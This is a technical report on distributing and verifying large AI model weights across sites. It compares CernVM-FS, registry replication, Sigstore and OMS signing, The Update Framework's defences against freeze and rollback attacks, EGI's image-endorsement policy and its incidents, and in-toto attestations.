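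CernVM-FS hashes files with SHA-1 by default, the same weak function that Git has traditionally used. It also supports RIPEMD-160 and SHAKE-128, but its documentation generally advises publishers to keep the default. An outsider still has no practical way to create a different file with the same hash as an existing one, so the risk comes mainly from dishonest authors.

The CernVM-FS client stores each download in a temporary folder, checks its hash and then moves it into the cache. It then treats the cached file as valid, although an administrator can run a separate tool to look for corruption. The design therefore protects a site against faulty mirrors, but it does not protect an outside developer against a dishonest site.

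### How updates reach CernVM-FS clients

A client checks for a new revision every four minutes by default. The publisher sets this interval, called the time-to-live, and the documentation recommends at least one minute. A client that uses a replica can get the new revision only after the replica has copied it.

CernVM-FS's *Setting up a Replica Server (Stratum 1)* leaves the replication schedule to the replica's administrator. The replication software performs the same integrity checks as the client and uses the catalogues to work out which files to transfer. OSG's *Install a CVMFS Stratum 1*, a guide from a US research computing consortium, sets the replica to look for changes every five minutes. With these settings, a client waits up to nine minutes for a change, plus the time the replica needs to copy the files.

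Two replicas can temporarily hold different revisions. The CernVM-FS documentation warns administrators not to put two independent replicas behind the same address, because a client could get a new catalogue from one and then request files that the other doesn't have yet. A developer who serves 80 weight files from several mirrors could have the same problem. A site might download the new manifest and 50 new files, then reach a mirror that still has the old version. The digest check would reject the old files, but the site could not start the new model until that mirror was updated.

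Stored files can also become corrupted over time. CernVM-FS recommends a daily job that starts a slow check of the replica's files. On a large replica, the check runs for many days, and by default it covers each repository at most once every 30 days.

CernVM-FS also distributes container images, including through a public collection at CERN called unpacked.cern.ch. A user adds the name of an image to a list, and someone vets the request before accepting it. A program then unpacks the image and publishes its files. The program keeps checking the original registry, and if the image's owner moves the tag to new content, the change usually reaches CernVM-FS in about 15 minutes.

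The vetting therefore applies to a name, and the content behind that name can change afterwards. A request can use an asterisk to cover all of an image's tags, including future ones. Clients can verify that they have exactly what CERN published, but that content may not have been reviewed.

Downloading on demand saves a lot of data for these images. Blomer looked at three physics images at CERN, each used on more than 250 machines. The machines had cached only 2% to 9% of each image, because most programs never open most of the files in an image.

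Model weights would not benefit in the same way, because a program normally loads all of them. Every machine would request the full 400 GB, and only the site's proxy could reduce the traffic from outside. Blomer describes the network as well established for small objects, but weight files are large. A publisher can instead list large files as "external", so clients download them from other web servers but still check their hashes against the signed catalogue.

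CernVM-FS is less suited to secret weights. It can restrict a repository to authorised users, but replicas then cannot copy the repository and site proxies cannot cache it, so the developer would lose most of the distribution network.

### Replication between registries

Registries can also copy images directly to one another. According to Harbor's *Creating a Replication Rule*, an administrator can start the copying by hand, schedule it, or have Harbor copy an image as soon as someone uploads it or changes its tag. GitLab's *Container registry for a secondary site* describes a similar system, in which uploading an image to the main site triggers replication to the secondary sites.

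Immediate copying also spreads mistakes immediately. If an intruder moves a tag, as in the Trivy attack, an event-based rule sends the malicious image to the other registries at once. Scheduled copying gives the owner some time to notice, but it delays security fixes by the same amount. A rule that copies only images whose digests are on the reviewer's signed list would avoid this trade-off.

CERN's registry can push images to another registry or pull them from one, and CERN uses this replication to exchange images with public clouds and keep up with outside registries. CERN (2022) reports that the registry accepts machine-learning models as artefacts. The same tools could therefore replicate a model, but CERN's reports give no example of the registry copying weights of hundreds of gigabytes between sites. Published experience with images may not apply to files of that size, where one failed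 transfer can waste an hour.

Some tools only report a mismatch by default. *GlanceSync* copies images from one master Glance catalogue to those of other regions. If a region's version of an image has a different checksum from the master's, the program prints a warning and leaves the image in place unless the administrator tells it to overwrite. This protects a region's own changes, but the wrong image stays available until someone acts on the warning.

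Harbor Satellite is a newer system for organisations with many locations. According to Harbor, an administrator uses a central service called Ground Control to assign groups of images to sites. A small program at each site, the satellite, periodically fetches the list of images it should have and copies those images to local storage. It also sends back status reports, so the administrator can look for sites that have fallen behind.

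Harbor stores each site's list and configuration in the registry as OCI artefacts, so they have digests too. A developer could record the digest of each of the 12 sites' lists and later show which images it had assigned on a given day. For a site with no network connection, Harbor can deliver the images as a signed bundle instead.

### How long 12 sites take to receive a new version

Suppose the developer approves a corrected model and adds it to the catalogue. Each of the 12 sites checks it every four hours, as EGI's appliance did, and the sites started their timers independently. Each site's wait is then equally likely to be anything from zero to four hours, and averages two hours.

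The last site takes much longer than the mean. The probability that one site checks within t hours is t/4. The probability that all 12 do so is (t/4)^12, which is 1 in 4,096 for two hours and about 3% for three hours. For n sites and an interval of T hours, the expected wait for the last site is

E(last) = T × n/(n + 1) = 4 × 12/13 ≈ 3.7 hours

The expected wait for the first site is T/(n + 1), or about 18 minutes. The sites therefore hold a mixture of old and new versions for about 3.4 hours on average, not counting transfer time. During this time, users could get different answers depending on which site handles their request.

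Transferring 400 GB takes 5 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and 53 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Including the wait, the expected total for the last site is about 3 hours 47 minutes with the faster connection and 4 hours 35 minutes with the slower one. A site that misses a check because of a fault waits another four hours.

Checking more often is an easy way to shorten the wait. At OSG's interval of five minutes, the expected wait for the last site falls to under five minutes. The manifest is less than 100 KB, so 12 sites that each download it 288 times a day transfer less than 350 MB a day in total, which is less than a thousandth of the model's size.

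A push design removes the wait but starts all the transfers together. Twelve copies come to 4.8 TB, which takes 64 minutes to send from a server with a 10 Gbit/s connection, even if every site can receive data faster. Transfers also start together in a pull design if all the sites check on the hour. Regional mirrors reduce the load but add another delay while each mirror gets its copy.

The amount of data a site must fetch depends on what changed. Since registries store each file under its digest, a site that already has 79 of the 80 weight files needs to fetch only the remaining 5 GB, which takes 40 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. However, further training usually changes values throughout the model, which makes every file new.

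### Outages and withdrawn images

| Design | Delay after publication | During a central outage | Removing a withdrawn image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | Up to one interval, plus the transfer | Sites keep using their full local copies | At the next check, if the program also removes images |
| Push | Transfer time only, if the site is reachable | The same, but the sender must retry missed deliveries | Immediate, if the rule includes deletions |
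| On demand | Minutes for the new catalogue, then a short wait as each file loads | Cached files still work, but others depend on a replica or proxy | Files disappear from the folder at the next update |

A complete local copy is the best protection against an outage. In the setup guide for Satellite (Harbor, 2026), the administrator tests this by shutting down the central services and checking that the site can still load an image. With CernVM-FS, a machine that has cached 5% of an image may stop working when a program opens a file from the other 95%, unless a replica or proxy can supply the file. A model server would have this problem at its next restart.

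Withdrawing an image is easier to overlook because a system can copy new images correctly and never delete old ones. Harbor does not copy deletions under manual or scheduled rules, and does so under event-based rules only if the administrator selects that option. In the 12-site example, the developer could delete a faulty model from the main registry in September and find it still available at all 12 sites.

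EGI's earlier programs handled this better, since both vmcatcher and cloudkeeper could respond when an image was no longer on the list. But removing an image from Glance only prevents new machines from starting with it. A virtual machine already started from the image has its own disk and keeps running. A model that a program has loaded into memory also stays there until someone stops the program.

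The developer therefore needs to know where the withdrawn version is in use. EGI's providers send usage records to a central database, and each record lists the site, the virtual machine's start and end times, and its image identifier. A developer with similar records could look up which of the 12 sites still had to restart their servers. The records come from the sites themselves, so they help catch honest mistakes but not an operator who wants to hide something.

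A site that has lost contact with the catalogue cannot learn about a withdrawal. Expiry dates limit how long it keeps using the old version, if its software enforces them. EGI's images were valid for up to 12 months. Signatures on a CernVM-FS whitelist last 30 days by default, or 7 days if the master key is on a smart card. Shorter periods end the use of a withdrawn model sooner, but the publisher must renew its signatures more often. If it misses a renewal, sites that enforce the date will reject the model even if nothing is wrong with it.

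## How does a site know that a signature is genuine and the version current?

A site that has copied a model from a catalogue can check the files against a signed manifest, but it also needs to know who signed the manifest and whether the developer has since replaced the model. Identifying the signer requires a reliable link between a public key and a person or organisation. The site needs another way to check that the model is current, because a signature on an old version stays valid after a new one comes out.

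### Long-lived keys, X.509 certificates and login identities

The oldest method uses a long-lived key pair. The developer keeps one private key for years, and each site installs the matching public key once, by a trusted route. This requires no outside service, but anyone who copies the private key can sign models in the developer's name, and the developer may not find out. Some developers keep the key in a hardware device such as a smart card. The model-signing tool on PyPI, the main registry of Python software, supports such devices.

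An X.509 certificate is a signed document that links a public key to a named holder for a limited period. A certificate authority (CA) checks the holder's identity and issues the certificate. A site that trusts the CA can accept signatures from many developers without installing a key for each one. If someone steals a developer's key, the CA can revoke the certificate, but this protects only the sites whose software checks for revocations. Developers can also issue their own self-signed certificates, which add a name and an expiry date to the key, but nobody else has confirmed the name. Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

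Key expiry dates are awkward for models that stay in use for years. A signature alone does not prove when it was made, so a site cannot tell whether the key had already expired. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that on Maven Central, the main registry of Java software, 16.8% of files whose keys had expired by the time of the study were signed after the expiry date.

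Sigstore, a free public service with open-source tools, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The developer signs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub or Google, and receives a certificate valid for ten minutes.

| Method | What the site has to trust | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Its own copy of the public key | Sign models until every site removes the key |
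| X.509 certificate | The certificate authority | Sign models until the certificate expires or the sites learn that the CA has revoked it |
| Sigstore | The login provider and Sigstore's services | Very little with a stolen key, but a stolen login works until the owner recovers the account |

### Signing a model with Sigstore

Suppose the developer in the 12-site example signs version 1 of the model with the account release@lab.example. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, describe the process, which takes a single command:

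1. The signing program hashes the model's files and lists the digests in a manifest.
2. The developer logs in, and the login provider returns a token, which is a short-lived signed message that confirms the account name. An automated job gets a token that names the job instead.
3. The program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to release@lab.example.
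4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which nobody needs again.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. This is a public record that only allows additions, so outsiders can detect it if someone removes or alters an entry. Rekor returns the time of the new entry and a proof that the log contains it.
6. The program saves the signed manifest, the certificate and Rekor's proof in one file, called a bundle.

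Rekor's proof is short because the log is a Merkle tree. Kalu and colleagues report that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its public release in 2021. In a single tree of that size, a proof takes 832 bytes.

### Checking the signature

The site runs a program called a verifier, and has to name the signer it expects:

```
model_signing verify sigstore --signature model.sig \
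    --identity "release@lab.example" \
    --identity_provider "<address of the login provider>" \
    model-folder
```

After comparing the files with the signed manifest, the verifier checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and the certificate with Fulcio's public key. It then uses Rekor's proof to confirm that the log contains the signature, and the entry's time to confirm that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. The signature therefore remains usable long after the ten-minute certificate expires. Finally, the verifier compares the account name and login provider in the certificate with those in the command.

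This last comparison is essential because Fulcio issues certificates to anyone who has an account with a supported login provider. An attacker can alter the weights and sign them with their own account, producing a genuine certificate and log entry in which only the name is wrong. The site also has to specify the login provider, since the same account name could belong to different people at two providers.

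If an automated job signs the model, the site should accept signatures only from that exact job. A site that accepts signatures from any job in the developer's organisation would also accept a model signed by a poorly protected test job. This check would not stop an attack like the one on TanStack, in which malicious code ran inside the right job.

The site has to learn the expected identity by a trusted route, such as its contract with the developer. This is easier than securely getting a digest for each release, because the identity normally stays the same.

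### What the transparency log can detect

Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default way to sign models, partly because it considers "split-view attacks", in which different users receive different models under the same name, impossible with a log. That claim goes too far, because someone who controls the signing account can sign two models and enter both signatures in the log. The copy at each of the 12 sites would then pass the signature check. The log makes both signatures public, so the developer can notice the extra one, but only if somebody monitors the log. A developer who released one model in June and finds two log entries for that month should investigate.

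The log also doesn't record where a copy came from. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, points out that a file uploaded to two registries carries the same Sigstore signature in both. This matters when a program searches a private and a public registry for the same package name and picks the attacker's package from the public one. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, proposes that each registry add its own signature to the files it distributes. The choice of registry matters less for a site that names the expected signer and checks the digest. Such a site can use any mirror, as long as it has another way to detect an old version.

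### The OpenSSF Model Signing format and its use by model hubs

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) works with all of the methods in the table above. According to Maruseac and colleagues, a developer can sign with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a company's own certificate system, or a public or private Sigstore service. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

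OMS always stores the signature in Sigstore's bundle format, even if the developer never used Fulcio or Rekor, so a site cannot assume that a "Sigstore bundle" has a log entry. Red Hat explains that if the developer signed with a key, the bundle contains the public key or the certificates. The site still has to compare these with a copy obtained through a trusted route.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all NVIDIA-published models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, which it says made it the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA signs each version using a certificate just before publication, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. One of its examples is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA published it, but is not a signature from Meta.

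NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from NGC, which also supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three, and the signature check would still pass. A site can avoid this by downloading the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through another channel, and using the saved copy for every later check.

It is less clear whether ordinary models on Kaggle, Google's data science platform, now come with signatures. OpenSSF says that it integrated OMS into Kaggle, but the same account calls the work an experiment and describes a prototype that would sign models automatically during upload. The DevConf.CZ talk *Taming the Wild West of ML* (2025) also covers Google engineers' experience with the integration, but neither account settles the question.

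In April 2025, Red Hat described integrating model signing with Hugging Face as a future possibility. Later that year, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarised Hugging Face's protections as scans for malware, unsafe file formats and leaked passwords, without mentioning model signatures. There is no clear public evidence that Hugging Face has since begun to check OMS signatures itself. Even without its support, developers can upload a signature file with the model, and users can run the verifier themselves.

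However, many people run compressed versions that someone else made from the original weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature on the original does not show that a compressed file was faithfully derived from it.

### How often publishers sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signing on four registries, using packages with at least five versions. These are their figures for 2023:

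| Registry | Signed | Valid signatures among those | Policy on signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 97.1% of files | 72.9% | Required since 2005 |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% of tags | 100% | Optional, with a built-in tool |
| PyPI (Python) | 0.2% of files | 48.4% | Discouraged, and removed in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% of commits | 23.9% | None stated |

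On Hugging Face, authors signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and the website marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits. A signed commit is also weaker evidence than a signed model, because it covers only one set of changes, and earlier or later changes may be unsigned.

The registry's rules had the most effect on whether authors signed their packages. Nearly all packages on Maven Central are signed because it requires signatures, whereas the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks, had no discernible effect on signing rates. Docker Hub's built-in tool prevents users from uploading faulty signatures, but few people used it. Once an author had signed one version of a package, later versions were about 40 times as likely to be signed as the average package, except on Maven Central, where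 nearly everyone signs anyway.

These figures predate OMS and do not show current rates for models. McCann notes that PyPI has since adopted signed statements based on Sigstore, in 2024. Still, the results suggest that good tools alone will not lead most developers to sign their models, and that a hub would have to require signing or do it for them.

### What practitioners say about Sigstore

Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, 13 of whom said their organisations used Sigstore. Eight praised how easy it was to use, and several were glad to be rid of long-lived keys. Six had problems with the transparency log. Some worried that a public log would expose details about private products, and others could not use it on isolated networks. Four hit the public service's limit on how many signatures it accepts in a given time. This limit should rarely affect a model developer,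 who needs only one signature for a manifest covering 80 weight files.

Organisations can run a private copy of Sigstore to avoid the public log. Only two participants had managed to set one up, and others complained about poor instructions. Of the eight who used Rekor, Sigstore's log, three were still trying it out. One participant mentioned the work of monitoring the log. Without monitoring, many forged signatures would go unnoticed.

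The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, starting with the organisers of a large software conference, so the group probably had more expertise than most engineers. A five-month follow-up survey produced only seven usable responses. Another study, *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), covers five systems of this kind, and its title expresses a similar conclusion.

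### Why a valid signature can belong to an old version

The signature on version 1 stays valid after the developer releases version 2. The files, certificate and log entry don't change, so the verifier still accepts them. An attacker who knows of a flaw in version 1 can therefore keep serving the old model without stealing a key or altering a file.

The Update Framework's *Security* describes three attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers a site files older than those it has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps showing the site the files it already has, so it never learns of newer ones. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that are individually genuine but were never available together.

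A site can prevent a rollback on its own by storing the highest version number it has accepted, as CernVM-FS clients do with revisions. This does not help against a freeze, because the site receives nothing older than what it has, or help a new site, which has no stored version number.

### The Update Framework's four roles

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates safely through mirrors that may be faulty or malicious. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The Update Framework divides the work of signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

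| Role | Contents of the file it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each needs | Continued use of stolen keys, since root can replace them |
| Targets | The digest and size of each approved file | Substituted files |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Mix-and-match attacks |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the latest snapshot file | Freeze attacks |

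All four files have a version number and an expiry date. To prevent rollbacks, clients must not replace a file with an older version. They also must not trust an expired file.

At each check, the client first looks for a new root file. It then downloads the small timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot file, which identifies the current targets files. If these list a new model, the client downloads it and compares its size and digest with the listed values. The client uses the time at the start of the update for all its expiry checks, because a timestamp file could otherwise expire during the 53 minutes it takes to download 400 GB at 1 Gbit/s.

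The snapshot file matters most when several teams publish parts of the same system. Suppose one team signs a targets file for the weights and another signs one for the container image. Both teams release version 2, and the new weights need a safety filter that is only in the new image. A malicious mirror could offer version 2 of the weights with version 1 of the image. Both targets files would have valid signatures and might not have expired, but the current snapshot file lists version 2 of both, so the client rejects the combination. A single manifest for the whole release, as described earlier, would also prevent this.

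Dividing the roles also limits the damage from a stolen key. An automated service renews the timestamp file, so the timestamp key has to be on a networked machine, where theft is more likely. A thief with only this key could keep renewing the timestamp for an old snapshot until the snapshot file expired. The thief could not get a new model accepted, because that takes the targets keys, which TUF requires developers to keep out of automated use.

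### How a 24-hour expiry limits the deception

Suppose version 1 of the model has a flaw and the developer publishes version 2 at noon on 10 September. The developer's service signs a new timestamp file every six hours, and each one is valid for 24 hours. One of the 12 sites checks for updates every four hours through a mirror that keeps serving version 1:

```
10 Sept  08:00  service signs the last timestamp file for version 1
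         12:00  developer publishes version 2
         14:00  site checks and gets the 08:00 file, which is still valid
         ...
11 Sept  06:00  site checks and gets the same file, which is still valid
         08:00  the file expires
         10:00  site checks and reports a possible freeze attack
```

The mirror deceives the site for 22 hours. In general, the time is

T = L − a + w

where L is the lifetime of a timestamp file, a is the age of the last old one when the new version appears, and w is the wait between its expiry and the site's next check. Here T = 24 − 4 + 2 = 22 hours. The longest possible time is 24 + 4 = 28 hours, when the last old file is brand new and the site checks just before it expires. With only the 12-month expiry that EGI allowed for images, the mirror could have continued for up to a year.

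A client that follows TUF's published procedure could keep relying on an expired timestamp file. If the client receives the same version of the file that it already has, it stops without reporting an error, before it reaches the step that checks the expiry date. The site should make sure that its software also checks the date on the stored file, in keeping with TUF's general rule against trusting expired files.

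After the warning, the site still lacks version 2. It can try another mirror, but if an attacker controls its whole connection, the site has to choose between running a possibly outdated model and shutting it down. TUF deliberately leaves this decision to the software that uses it. A rule to shut down protects users if the old version has a dangerous flaw, but it also lets anyone who can block the connection for a day take the model offline.

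The developer also has to keep the timestamp service running. If the service issues a new file every six hours, the developer has at least 18 hours to repair a failure before sites start reporting false alarms. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this renewal the most controversial part of TUF because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader for replicated models because a mirror can also fall behind by accident, which the expiry date reveals too.

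### Withdrawing a model

The developer may want to withdraw version 1 before version 2 is ready. Sigstore has no way to cancel a single signature. The log keeps the entry permanently, and the bundle still passes the verifier's checks. Revoking an X.509 certificate is often too broad, because it can invalidate every other model the developer signed with the same key.

With TUF, the developer signs a new targets file that leaves out version 1. Sites learn of this at their next check, though in the example above a mirror can hide it for at most 28 hours. A developer who doesn't use TUF could instead publish a signed list of withdrawn digests, but the list would also need a short expiry date.

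The site also needs its own rule for copies it already has, such as comparing them with the current targets file at each check and stopping any program that uses a withdrawn model.

### Lost and stolen keys

A developer who loses a private key can no longer sign new versions, but if the key is stolen, someone else can. Theft also makes old signatures doubtful, because the thief can put any date on a forged one. A log helps because it records when each signature was entered. If the key was stolen on 5 July, sites can still accept signatures logged before that date.

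Sigstore users have no long-lived key to lose, but they depend on their login accounts and on Fulcio. Someone who broke into Fulcio could issue certificates in anyone's name. One practitioner interviewed by Kalu and colleagues was uneasy about this and was looking at OpenPubkey, which works directly with the login provider.

TUF protects its most important keys by requiring several signatures. For example, the developer could give five people one root key each and require any three to sign. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The developer can also lose two keys and still replace them. The risk of theft would be higher if all five people kept their keys in the same office, because the thefts would not be independent.

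To replace root keys, the developer signs a new root file with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. Clients can then accept the new keys without anyone visiting the sites. If a thief gets three of the five root keys, this method no longer works, and each site has to obtain the new keys by a separate trusted route. In that case, TUF advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines.

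A thief who has the timestamp key can also sign a timestamp file with an enormous version number, which makes all later genuine files look like rollbacks. The TUF term for this is a fast-forward attack. To recover, the developer replaces the timestamp key through the root file, and clients then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and start again.

### Sites without internet access

A site on an isolated network can still check a Sigstore signature, because the bundle contains the certificate and the proof from Rekor. The site needs Sigstore's public keys, which staff can bring in on a disk and must update when the keys change. It cannot search Rekor for suspicious entries, so the developer or another site has to do that. If this is too complicated, the developer can sign with an ordinary key or certificate.

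Showing that the version is current is harder. If a courier brings a disk once a week, a timestamp file valid for 24 hours will be expired for most of that week. The developer could sign a separate timestamp file for isolated sites and make it valid for ten days, which allows for a delivery up to three days late. A dishonest courier could then hide a new version for about ten days instead of one.

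The disk should also contain every root file issued since the last delivery, because TUF clients accept root files only in sequence. The site's clock has to be right as well. If someone sets it back by a month, the client will accept a timestamp file that expired last week.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, an intruder gained access to part of Hugging Face's production systems and to several of its credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and described the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean".

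The statement about the container images is stronger than a finding of no evidence of tampering, which a company can reach by not looking in the right place. But Hugging Face did not explain how it had verified the images or what it had compared them with. The disclosure contains no list of digests and no outside report on the models or images, although the company says it was working with outside forensic specialists. Its conclusions may well be right, but downloaders can't check them from the disclosure.

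A signature from the model's developer would allow a check that doesn't depend on Hugging Face, provided that Hugging Face never had the private key or access to the signing account. Even months later, a site that downloaded a model during the intrusion could run the verifier with the developer's name and find out whether the files had changed since the developer signed them. The intruder could still have put back an older signed version, so the site would also need TUF or a current list from the developer.

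Signed commits would have been much less useful. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, and the company declined their request for access. Users therefore had to rely on Hugging Face's website to check whether a signature was valid, and an intruder might be able to change what the website displays. Automatic signing during upload could have a similar weakness if the hub holds the signing key.

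In the 12-site example, the reviewer recorded the digests of all 80 weight files on 1 June, before the intrusion. Any site that downloaded the model in July could compare its copy with that record, even if the developer had never signed anything. Most models on Hugging Face have no such independent record to compare against.

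## How is a review tied to the exact copy that is distributed?

A developer's signature shows who released a model, but not whether anyone reviewed it. A site that wants to run only reviewed models also needs a declaration from the reviewer that identifies the exact files. Particle physicists and their computing centres began drafting rules for such declarations in 2010, when they had to decide whose virtual machine images to trust. Reviewers can now make the same kind of declaration in a signed statement that software can check.

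### Endorsers and operators

In 2008 and 2009, physicists started asking to run their own images at shared computing sites. According to *The HEPiX Virtualisation Working Group* (Cass, 2012), the sites worried about users having uncontrolled root access, or full control of a machine. They also had to keep the activity logs that security policies required. The HEPiX group solved this by having a person, called an endorser, guarantee that sites can use an image safely.

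JSPG's *Policy Trusted Virtual Machines* (2010), a draft from a security policy group for research grids, required endorsers to sign a list of the hashes of all the images they currently endorsed, with an issue time and an expiry time. The draft left several questions open, including whether endorsers should be legally liable and who should decide which endorsers to trust. The group also debated whether one person could endorse a whole image, or whether each supplier of added software should endorse its own part. AI developers face a similar question, because someone who is good at testing a model's behaviour may know little about the security of its container image.

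EGI later broadened the policy to cover its cloud. EGI's *Security Policy for the Endorsement and Operation of Virtual Machine Images* (2015), a draft revision, divides the work like this:

| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Endorser | A person or team appointed by the federation, a research community or a site | Check the image, sign for it, keep a history and withdraw the endorsement when necessary |
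| Operator | Usually whoever has root access to the running machine | Install security updates, keep logs, respond to incidents and answer for anything added at start-up |
| Site | The data centre that supplies the hardware | Decide whether to run the image, and keep records that link network activity to a machine and its operator |

The operator can be the site or an outside research group. If it is an outside group, the site has no direct relationship with the endorser, and EGI lets the site restrict what the machine can reach on the network.

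EGI lists version 4 of the policy as approved by its executive board. The policy also binds participants in WLCG, the computing grid that processes data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. WLCG's *Security Contacts* lists its latest update as 10 October 2016.

### What an endorsement means

Endorsers confirm that the image was built according to the policy and that they know of no reason to distrust it. Jouvin (2011) writes in *WLCG Trusted Virtual Images* that endorsers "certify (not validate)" the image. An endorsed image could therefore contain a physics program that gives wrong results.

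HEPiX members described two ways for sites to handle endorsed images. In Jouvin's account, a site administrator had to approve each endorsed image before anyone could start it. A year later, Cass wrote that sites should choose which endorsers to trust and then run those endorsers' images without inspecting or manually approving them. With 12 sites and one release a month, the first method takes 144 site approvals a year on top of the endorser's 12 checks. The second needs no site approvals, but an endorser's mistake reaches every site that trusts them.

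Under both methods, a site could not patch an image. A site with a concern had to refuse to run the image and tell the endorser. This rule kept all copies identical, so one corrected image could fix the problem everywhere.

### The checks and who was responsible

EGI's *Virtual Machine Image Endorsement* describes how staff prepared an image for AppDB, the catalogue EGI used at the time. They removed passwords, accounts and certificates, turned off unnecessary services and closed unneeded network ports. They then started the image on a network with no outside connection and ran security tools against it. Lynis checked the configuration from inside the machine, and Nmap probed the machine from outside for open ports. EGI also recommended OpenVAS, which scans for vulnerabilities, and Metasploit, which tries known attacks.

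EGI's own staff managed the general-purpose images. For an image made for one research community, an expert from that community was "fully responsible" for the endorsement. The 2015 draft adds that whoever appoints an endorser must take responsibility for the endorser's actions.

The endorser's responsibility ends when they withdraw the endorsement. The operator is responsible for whatever happens after contextualisation, the step in which a machine receives its local settings and passwords as it starts. An earlier draft from EGI also required operators to run only images that were still endorsed. The 2015 draft drops that requirement and asks operators to make sure their machines comply with existing security policies.

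The 2015 draft makes endorsers protect sites from liability only for breaches of software licences, so "responsible" did not necessarily mean that the endorser would pay for damage. For security problems, endorsers have to help with the investigation, and EGI, the sites or the research communities can block the image.

Endorsers also have to keep a history of every image they have endorsed. Each record names the individual endorser, even if a team did the work, and lists the exact version of all installed software. If someone finds a flaw in a software library, the endorser can search these records for every image that contains that library.

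### Withdrawing an endorsement

*HEPIX VWG Image transfer* (Synge, 2011) explains why HEPiX chose signed lists of images over a separate signature for each image. An image is endorsed only while it is on the current list, so the endorser can withdraw it by publishing a new list without it. The list's version number guards against rollback attacks. Synge's example list was valid for 28 days, which is far safer than the 2499 expiry date in EGI's later example.

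Under CERN's *VMIC Use Cases and Requirements*, a site that stops trusting an endorser removes all of that person's images from its approved list. If an endorser leaves a research community, the community can either revoke all their images or appoint a successor, who has to endorse the images again. AI developers need a similar plan for reviewers, since a reviewer could resign, lose a signing key or turn out to have approved models without testing them.

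### Two incidents at EGI

In October 2014, attackers took over machines started from two AppDB images and used them to flood other computers with traffic. The images contained the Tomcat web server with its management page switched on and its default username and password, both "admin", unchanged. A check for default passwords would have found this. EGI-CSIRT's *EGI-20141024-01 FedCloud incident at CESNET* (2014), a report by EGI's security incident team, lists "unclear how the policy on VM endorsement is in effect" among the problems. The team received the details late on a Friday evening, and the last of the four affected sites confirmed removing the machines 60 hours later, on Monday morning.

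In May 2016, attackers gained root access to a machine that had started from an endorsed image. EGI-CSIRT's *FedCloud Incident* (2016) traces the compromise to a script that the machine downloaded during contextualisation. The script opened the user's home folder to the whole internet, and attackers put their own login keys in it. The site that supplied the script said it had fixed the problem, but on 26 May EGI-CSIRT learned of another compromised machine with the same attack pattern.

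The endorser's checks could not have caught this, and a digest check would have passed, because the script was not part of the image. EGI-CSIRT concluded that contextualisation makes endorsement "useless". A month later, Kouril, Gabriel and Brillault (2016) reached a more limited conclusion in *EGI-CSIRT Operational Security*. They found endorsement expensive, since it takes several experts to create, check and maintain the images, but very useful where users cannot change the machine. It fails when users have root access and can install their own software.

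JSPG's 2010 draft prohibited root access for users, and Jouvin limited contextualisation to tasks such as connecting a machine to the site's logging system. EGI's cloud later gave users much more freedom but still relied on endorsement. An AI site would make the same mistake if it let operators add adapters, plug-ins or start-up scripts to a reviewed model and still called the result reviewed.

EGI SVG, the federation's software vulnerability group, also found that ordinary users on some OpenStack sites could bypass endorsement by uploading an image and giving it the metadata of a trusted one. AppDB then showed the image as trusted, even if it was malicious. The group rated the risk as high. The flaw arose because AppDB identified images by metadata that users could edit. Comparing the images' digests would have exposed the substitution.

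### in-toto statements

A site's software can enforce an endorsement only if the endorsement is machine-readable. in-toto is an open framework for signed claims about software. As Xygeni's *Attestation format* explains, each signed claim has three layers. The predicate contains the claim itself, the statement connects the claim to a particular file, and the envelope holds the signature.

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the middle layer, which has four fields:

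- `_type` gives the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the artefacts that the claim is about, each with at least one digest.
- `predicateType` says what kind of claim it is.
- `predicate` contains the details.

Software matches a statement to a file only by the file's digest. The statement can also name the file, but the name is optional and doesn't prove anything. Matching by digest prevents the kind of substitution that EGI SVG found, as long as the site computes the digest itself.

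A subject can have several digests from different hash functions, and under in-toto's rules a file matches if any one of them matches. A reviewer who adds an MD5 digest to the SHA-256 one therefore weakens the statement, because a substituted file needs to match only the MD5 digest. The two parties must agree on which hash functions are acceptable, and the site should ignore MD5 and SHA-1.

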